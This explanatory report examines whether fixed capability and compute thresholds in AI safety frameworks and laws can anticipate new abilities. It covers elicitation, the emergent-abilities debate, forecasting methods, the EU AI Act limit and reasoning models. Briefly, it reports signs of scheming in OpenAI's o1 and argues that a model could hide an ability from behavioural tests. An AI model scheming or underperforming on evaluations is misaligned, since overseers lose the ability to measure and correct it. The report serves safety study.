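# Whether fixed AI capability thresholds can anticipate qualitatively novel properties

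## What a fixed threshold is and what it would have to detect

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, that triggers stated duties once an AI system reaches it. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until it has certain safeguards. Developers make such promises in safety frameworks, published policies that link thresholds to safeguards, the first of which date from late 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and nine used capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

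These limits are fixed because whoever sets them chooses the ability and the level before the system exists. This lets outsiders hold a company to its word and gives the company time to build safeguards, but it requires knowing in advance what to look for. A new AI system may do more of what its predecessors did, or it may do something they could not do at all. A limit that tracks steady progress well could still miss a new ability.

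### From a feared harm to a duty

The usual procedure starts with a harm and ends with a duty. Its steps are easiest to follow for biological weapons, the main example in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). This guide comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

1. Experts settle on a harm, say an attacker with little training releasing a dangerous pathogen, and trace the routes by which it could come about. Developers call this threat modelling.
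2. They look for an ability on which the harm depends. If beginners fail mostly for want of laboratory skill, a model that supplies the skill removes what the Forum calls a bottleneck.
3. Evaluators build a test for that ability. They can put virology troubleshooting questions to the model, or give beginners a laboratory task with and without the model's help and compare how many succeed.
4. The developer decides which score counts as reaching the threshold. Expert performance is a common mark: while a beginner using the model works well below expert level, the developer can take the bottleneck to be intact.
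5. A duty follows, often in two stages. In the terms of Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a model first crosses an "enabling capability threshold", meaning that it could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and checks the result against a second threshold, which settles whether it may release the model or go on training it.

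Every step requires judgement. Experts can pick the wrong bottleneck, and the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way nobody tested. Many thresholds also refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, but Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says the industry has no agreed meaning for "significant". It advises developers to consider several tests together, because one result will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, but says nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

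### Capability, compute and risk

Some thresholds are set on something other than ability. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which serves as a proxy for its ability. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. Aviation has long used risk thresholds. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI risk threshold might require that the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

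A capability threshold sits between the two. One example in Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The brief also describes a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold, which Meta uses. The developer specifies an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that lead to it, then tests how much the model would help someone carry out a scenario.

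In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss three main types of threshold, based on training compute, capability and risk. They treat compute as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly tied to risk, so they would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

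The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical. Ability tracks risk better than compute does, and a company can test for ability with far less uncertainty than it can estimate risk. But the danger from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, and a test of the model measures none of these. A company that sets its thresholds by ability alone may tolerate much more risk in one field than in another without noticing. It may also set them too strictly if it asks only whether an ability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is.

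Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. First, the thresholds directly concern harm to society, so they cannot single out a harmless model or skill. Second, they allow a common unit, such as expected deaths, for risks from both hacking and biology, which helps a company allocate its safety effort well. Third, they require the company to act on its risk estimates. Fourth, they settle what is acceptable beforehand, when the company has less reason to rationalize a convenient answer. Fifth, they leave the choice of safeguards open, so regulators don't lock in measures that may soon be outdated.

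The first of the four arguments on the other side is that risk estimates are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and most methods handle rare catastrophes and "unknown unknowns" badly. Second, AI is a general-purpose technology, with more consequences than a developer can foresee or fairly be held responsible for. Third, a company that needs a low estimate in order to proceed has a motive to produce one. Fourth, people disagree about how much weight to give a human life or a future generation, and somebody must decide. Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to set a capability threshold at the level where risk would exceed it, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

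A risk threshold covers harm from any ability, including one that no rule mentions, but the risk estimate it relies on can still miss novel abilities. To estimate risk, analysts model the pathways from an AI system to harm, and any pathway they leave out adds nothing to the total. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a complete map is extremely difficult to make for a technology this general, and they suggest starting with a few key scenarios. They do see a use for direct risk estimates where capability thresholds are poorly set or become outdated. Analysts can revise an estimate after a near miss without waiting for a new list of abilities, but only if someone notices the near miss.

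Even a "fixed" threshold can shift, because it usually compares the model with a baseline that can move. According to METR, OpenAI measures help with known biological threats against the tools available in 2021, while other companies measure what a model adds to whatever is already on the market. The second method allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and none crosses the threshold, but the total grows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the harsher criticism that comparison with earlier AI systems gradually normalizes intolerable risks. Companies also revise the frameworks that set the thresholds. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds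 in it.

### Three ways a property can stand to a rule

A qualitatively novel property is an ability or tendency that earlier systems lacked, or showed too weakly for anyone to notice, rather than an increase in something evaluators already measure. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use (operating a screen and keyboard as a person would) and extended reasoning as examples. It advises assessing such gains separately, even when the model looks less capable on older tests. A new ability can therefore appear while scores on those tests stay flat or fall. It also need not be dangerous. The Forum suggests that basic computer use might need no further testing if it gives attackers nothing that existing methods don't.

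OpenAI's policy uses similar words to describe threats rather than abilities. Its "Critical" level, as METR quotes it, covers abilities that could create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". An ability could meet this definition even if the company had described it years earlier.

Whether a threshold can anticipate a property depends on how the rule covered that property, if at all, before it appeared. In the simplest case, evaluators already measure an ability that is rising, and they can see from a series of scores that it is approaching the threshold. They can still make mistakes. Close to the threshold, a small gain in score may conceal a large gain in danger, and a test no longer distinguishes between models when they all score near the top. Harder or more frequent tests can fix these measurement problems.

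People can also name an ability before any system has shown it. If they can describe it well enough to write a test, they can run that test on each new model until one passes, so a fixed threshold can work even though the property is new. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a level of this kind, since a developer must define at least one risk tier that its model has not reached. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is an example. It had been in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for more than a year when OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out such abilities in a coming model, Astra. The main hazard is timing, because a model can go from no ability to well beyond the threshold between two rounds of testing.

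If nobody has named a property, no one has written a test for it, so there is no score to compare with a limit, and the rule gives the same result whether or not the model has the property. Better tests of the listed abilities help only by luck. This gap follows from how developers choose thresholds. Google DeepMind, in the passage that METR reproduces, derives its levels from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Anthropic allowed for the gap in an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by stating that the thresholds represented its current understanding and that it might identify more later.

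*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, when the company's newest public model was GPT-4. A year later, OpenAI's o1 model showed signs of scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge, and the framework had no category for that. However, people outside OpenAI already had the concept and a way to measure it, because Pistillo's own organisation, Apollo Research, had built tests for scheming. A framework can therefore omit a property that others have already identified, and its writers can fix this kind of omission by reading more widely.

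Whether a policy has named a capability also depends on how broad its terms are. A policy that lists "cyberattacks" has in a sense named every way of carrying one out, but its tests may cover only a few. Broader terms cover more capabilities but are harder to turn into a score.

Developers have partial safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many set in advance a jump in general test scores, or a period of time, after which a model must undergo fuller assessment even if it seems far from any threshold. The stated reason is that abilities may emerge that routine tests would miss. Some developers also study how people use a model after release, or consult experts from fields outside their current list. The score and time triggers determine when a company reassesses a model but don't specify what it should look for.

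### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Even a well-chosen test can miss an ability that the model has, because the result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or extra training that evaluators use to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails a task when it must answer at once may succeed when it has a web browser, a way to run code and fifty attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about one test configuration if it doesn't state the elicitation method.

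The logic is simple enough to write down. Suppose evaluators try *k* methods of elicitation and obtain the scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ. The best they can report is the largest of these. The model's ability, in the sense that matters for safety, is the largest score that *any* method could obtain, including methods nobody has yet thought of, and this cannot be smaller. If the reported score reaches the threshold, the model has the ability. If it falls short, the evaluators know only that their *k* methods did not get there. (One exception runs the other way. A model that met the answers during training can score above its real ability.)

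The best case therefore matters more for a threshold than the average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that what an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and recommends small tests in which people intervene to remove incidental obstacles such as a failed connection. The Frontier Model Forum lists further practices: testing a version of the model with its refusals trained away, fine-tuning it for the task of concern, leaving a margin below the threshold, and treating each result as valid for a limited time. The last two matter because techniques improve after release. An unchanged model can fail a test with this year's tools and pass it with next year's, which will look to outside observers like a new ability.

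More elicitation narrows the gap between a model's measured and actual ability only if the model is trying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests can't set an upper limit on ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable enough model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. An evaluator able to draw finer distinctions might still tell them apart. A developer who infers from behaviour alone that an ability is absent is assuming that the model cooperated, whether or not the developer states this in the safety document.

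### Four questions for each case

A threshold can fail at any of these points, so a bad outcome alone does not show which part failed, and the threshold may not be the cause of a good one. Four questions help distinguish these cases.

1. Had anyone named the property beforehand? The rule itself may have listed it, or only researchers outside may have discussed it, or nobody at all.
2. Was there a test for it? A name without a test gives a rule nothing to act on, and a test with weak elicitation may give it a false negative.
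3. Did the rule respond before the property showed itself some other way? A threshold that a company declares crossed after an accident may still bring useful safeguards, but it has anticipated nothing.
4. What in fact revealed it? It could be a scheduled test, an outside researcher, a user, or damage to somebody's computers. Where a test found the property, it matters whether that test was looking for it or came upon it while measuring something else.

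## The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

If every new ability grew out of measurable progress in smaller models, the people who write thresholds could anticipate it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities do develop this way, largely over results from the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), a collection of tests. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks to test large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and unscrambling words to finding checkmate in one move. Scores on most tasks rose steadily as models grew, but on others they stayed near zero across several model sizes and then jumped.

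### Abilities missing from small models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of sudden abilities from BIG-bench and other published tests. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They plotted mostly existing results against the computation used in training, and looked for scores that stayed at the level of random guessing and then rose well above it.

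The best-known example is arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could suddenly solve some of the problems. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

In another case, experts misread a flat performance curve. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be to blame and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

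Two researchers on the paper by Wei and colleagues also sorted BIG-bench's tasks by hand, counting 210. They found 25 tasks on which ability emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, 42 more on which it emerged with PaLM, and 45 on which no model did better than guessing. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed emergence. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, although they supplied some of the earliest examples. Wei and colleagues called the 45 flat tasks prime candidates for future emergence. The list has held up well, since it includes program synthesis and a Python programming challenge, and later models learned to program.

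The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded on 14 tasks that larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

### A scoring rule that hides progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or digits in a sum. Suppose that the model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

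error(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* a positive constant and α negative.

The probability of getting one token right is then *p* = e^(−error), which climbs smoothly towards 1. But if the answer has *n* tokens and the examiner accepts only a perfect answer, the score is roughly *p*^*n*. (This treats mistakes as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they aren't, but find that the approximation reproduces the published curves well.)

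The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps that must all succeed. With ten steps, it gives these results:

| Success rate per step | Score if all ten steps must succeed | Chance that a 100-question test records no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | practically zero |

Raising the step rate from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the overall score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. A short test makes the jump look even sharper because the weakest model will usually score zero. Evaluators would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a step rate of 0.5.

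Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, at four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under the all-or-nothing rule, performance on the longer answers jumped. The researchers then counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each of the same answers. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size. When they applied the all-or-nothing rule to many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

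Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results for BIG-bench because they could not query several of the models. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. Two rules accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that awards full marks if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-bench tasks use those two rules. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

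Their test on LaMDA is better evidence because it changes only the scoring rule, not the task. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. The researchers could also create jumps. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only reconstructions whose error was below a cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly.

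Schaeffer and colleagues' paper was an Outstanding Paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and its title became better known than its caveats. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. He and his colleagues claim less in the paper, where they write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

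### What each threshold would have caught

Suppose a company decides in advance that a ten-step task becomes dangerous once a model completes it 30% of the time. Five successive generations of models would complete each step with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The fifth generation would cross the threshold, completing the whole task 35% of the time.

By the fourth generation, evaluators who score only completed tasks have seen completion rates of 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8% and 10.7%. If they extend the latest gain in a straight line, they expect about 19% in the fifth generation, well below the 30% limit. Evaluators who score single steps can predict when models will pass the limit from the first two generations, which have step rates of 0.5 and 0.6. A completion rate of 30% corresponds to a step rate of about 0.89, and a straight line through the first two rates passes 0.89 at the fifth generation.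 These evaluators therefore have three generations' notice.

A cautious company would add an early-warning threshold below the limit. If it sets the threshold at a 10% task completion rate, the fourth generation triggers the warning, one generation before the dangerous one. A threshold at a per-step success rate of 0.7 gives two generations of warning, but the company must then act on a model that completes the task less than 3% of the time. Its managers may reasonably ask why they should pay for safeguards against such a model.

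The example favors the finer measure because it assumes that the step rate rises steadily, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that mistakes are independent. At a step rate of 0.9, the completion rate could be anything from zero to 90%, depending on whether failures are spread across different attempts or concentrated in the same few. The formula would also fail for a model that corrects its own mistakes. Evaluators therefore can't convert a step score into a completion rate without observing some complete attempts.

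Harm may depend on whether a model completes a whole task. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei has defended the original reports on similar grounds, arguing that the right answer is what matters in arithmetic. A threshold on completed tasks measures the feared outcome more directly than a threshold on single steps. However, the number of attempts can matter as much as the scoring rule, because the success rate on a single attempt can understate the danger. An attacker whose model succeeds 2.8% of the time has about a 76% chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts, which is enough if failures have few consequences and the attacker can recognise a success.

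### Jumps that remain under a finer measure

Wei and colleagues had examined part of this objection themselves. In an appendix, they measured LaMDA's log-perplexity on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks where its scores had jumped. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting text. It improved steadily even among small models whose scores had not moved, so these models were making progress that could not be seen in their scores. But the researchers could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

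Three of the six tasks were multiple-choice. On these, log-perplexity fell for both the right and wrong options as models grew, and the two curves separated only at about the model size where accuracy rose. The smooth improvement on the right answer therefore did not show whether a model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also used every scoring rule BIG-bench provided, including several that give partial credit, to rescore three tasks that require written answers. The jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues can partly answer this, because their simulations show that partial credit alone does not guarantee a smooth measure: two common partial-credit rules, BLEU and ROUGE, can turn a small change in token errors into a steep change in score.

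Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found jumps that are harder to explain away. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they scored models by the probability assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure that should remove jumps created by the scoring method. They still found jumps on two standard tests, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and CommonsenseQA. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that some discontinuities remain even with continuous measures and one-step tasks.

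Some abilities may also be impossible for a small model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and the paper argues that solving the task at a given difficulty requires a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It refutes the broad claim that every jump comes from scoring, but Schaeffer and colleagues never made that claim in print. An artificial task also cannot show how many of the BIG-bench jumps had such a cause.

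Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues use it for sharp, unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, while Wei and colleagues use it for any ability that is absent in small models, present in large ones and not predictable from the small models' scores. An ability can improve smoothly on some measure and still meet the second definition if nobody has found that measure. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

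Reviewers have not agreed on one account of sudden abilities in language models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats unpredictability as inherent to these abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces them as sudden, then reports that the suddenness is contested.

### Forecasting a jump

Anyone setting a threshold needs to know whether researchers can predict a jump in ability before it happens. Two papers from 2024 made progress on this, and they differ in how much ability existing models must already show for the prediction to work.

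In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto suspected that earlier curves looked abrupt because they had so few points. With only five models spread across a huge range of sizes, a smooth but steep S-curve looks like a sudden jump. They gathered scores for 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones.

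Their method has three steps:

1. They take each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and compress them statistically into three numbers, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. These captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
2. They fit an S-curve linking those numbers to the score on the task of interest: score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃)).
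3. They fit the curve on weaker models only and check its predictions on stronger ones.

The researchers normally fitted their method to 47 models and tested it on another 30. It worked on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to leave more of the better models out of the fit, because so many already scored nearly perfectly that prediction would have been trivial. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse, because model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

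Because curves can easily overfit old data, Ruan and colleagues published theirs in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By September they had 20 such models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and they report that the predictions on the four tasks held up. This is a stronger test than most papers in this dispute offer. However, the method needs some models that already perform slightly above chance, because results from guessing alone show no trend to extrapolate.

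Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task, makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. So they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, recorded where the jump occurred each time, and extrapolated to where it would occur with almost no examples.

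They measure a model's progress by *L*, its prediction error during general training, and describe the jump as a flat line with a bend:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The score stays at *B*, the level expected from guessing, while the prediction error *L* is above *E*, and rises with slope *A* once *L* falls below *E*. The researchers then model *E* as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples *D*, using *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*, and estimate the constants from the fine-tuned models. Setting *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

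They fitted the curves to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

Those distances are short compared with the gaps in compute between models. The largest GPT-3 model used nearly 14 times the compute of the next largest, and the largest PaLM model used nearly nine times that of the one below it, so a forecast made on the smaller model would not have reached the larger one. Because the method works on partly trained models, a developer could perhaps use it to get some warning during a training run, before release but later than a safety planner would like.

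Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the APPS programming test. Meta's two smaller LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of its problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, within a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because no LLaMA 2 model of that size was available. The researchers caution that the method may not carry over to models with a different design or training method, and that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of AI agents.

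Later studies have made forecasting in general look less reliable than these successes suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores vary with prediction error and found a close fit to a linear trend, which would make forecasting simple, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. A poor linear fit doesn't rule out every kind of forecast, but a company cannot assume that its own task will follow a linear trend.

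*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes task scores as difficult to forecast, even with carefully built measures, and notes that performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves. The second pattern is a problem for thresholds because evaluators who saw an ability decline over several model generations would have good reason to test for it less often, and could then miss the improvement.

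*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well the best models perform at a given level of compute, rather than predicting one typical score. It does this because training applied after the main run can shift a model's scores considerably without changing the compute used in that run, so a forecast based on that compute alone can miss the shift. The estimate suits safety thresholds better, since they depend on what the best models can do, but it is still based on existing models and methods.

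### Somebody still has to choose the task

Every result so far concerns a task that someone had already written down. The first two of the four questions in the previous section are therefore easy to answer, because people had named the ability and built a test for it. A finer measure can improve the answer to the third question by giving evaluators warning before the ability becomes obvious, but it doesn't help with an ability that no one has listed.

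Finer measures are also harder to build for dangerous tasks. Partial credit is simple for an addition problem because each digit of the answer has one correct value. But an attack on a computer network may have many routes, and evaluators who award points for steps along one route could give a model no credit for progress along another. They need to know how the model might succeed before they can measure its partial progress.

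Measuring prediction error on general text avoids having to choose tasks, but a fall in the error doesn't show which abilities have improved. A long list of tasks doesn't test for abilities that aren't on it. BIG-bench was about as broad a list as anyone had made, and Wei and colleagues still thought that nobody knew the full range of tasks a model could perform when given a few examples.

Some of the reported jumps came from new ways of using models. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets the model to write out its intermediate steps before answering. This improved LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems only at about 68 billion parameters, so an evaluator who had tried it only on smaller versions would have had good reason to abandon it. Ruan and colleagues later used weak models' results to forecast how much the technique would help strong ones. They could do this because the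 technique was already known and they had scores with and without it.

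## Training-compute limits and the arrival of reasoning models

A regulator can measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations, without choosing tasks to test or knowing which abilities the training will produce. The European Union, the US federal government and California have all set limits on training compute. From 2024, however, AI companies found ways to make models much better at mathematics and programming with little extra training compute.

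### The limit in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 51 determines which models are in this class (current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page).

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which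 include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.

Because the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, the level it refers to rises over time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission does not understand "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. The figure of 10^25 is therefore a fixed proxy for a group of models that changes. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes it as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, for instance if better algorithms make models more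 capable with the same compute, and lets it do so by a delegated act, without a new law.

A company can contest the presumption by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the company, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The company cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk.

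The American limits are ten times higher. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden signed the order in 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, counts later rounds of training towards the total, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

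### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the model exists. For many language models, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The developer chooses *P* and *D* in advance. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data comes to about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the European limit.

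The developer can also start from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed achieved in practice. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

Either estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. The European Commission expects companies to make an estimate before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit. A capability test can't give a signal that early because there is no model to test yet.

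The other advantage of a compute limit is that it requires no list of capabilities. The Commission considered it infeasible to list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, so it adopted a lower limit of 10^23 operations as a guide to whether a model qualifies. It called compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present. The same reasoning applies to the higher limit, where a list would have to include dangers that nobody has seen yet.

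### How reasoning models gained ability

Language models get most of their training in a stage called pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then adjust the model in a shorter stage called post-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Its gains came from two mechanisms.

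One was reinforcement learning during post-training. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at breaking a problem into parts, checking its work and abandoning failed approaches.

The other was using more computation when answering. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing out more intermediate steps allows more computation on a hard problem. A user can also collect many answers to the same question and take the most common one.

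OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 better than 89%.

When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, o1's mathematics score rose from 74% to 83%. The model's training had not changed, so its training compute was the same for both scores.

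Reinforcement learning does add to the count, but at first it added very little. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until then used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling the post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the pre-training compute. In units where post-training starts at 1, the totals are:

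| Change | Pre-training | Post-training | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Triple pre-training | 300 | 1 | 301 |
| Triple post-training | 100 | 3 | 103 |

The two changes bring similar gains in ability, but one triples the total and the other raises it by 2%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. It calls this a rough figure that depends on the benchmark. If the estimate is right, a model that once needed 5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would need only about 5.5 × 10^24 in total, below the European limit. One that once needed 2 × 10^26 would need about 2.2 × 10^25, below California's.

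The European counting rules leave another gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore acquire abilities that took a lot of compute to develop while its own total stays low.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

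In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations of pre-training.

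Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning techniques and commercial pressure. OpenAI could get more from extra post-training than from extra pre-training, but applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than it could manage while competitors were catching up. If a regulator had set a limit just above GPT-4.5's training compute to catch the next advance, GPT-5 would have fallen below it.

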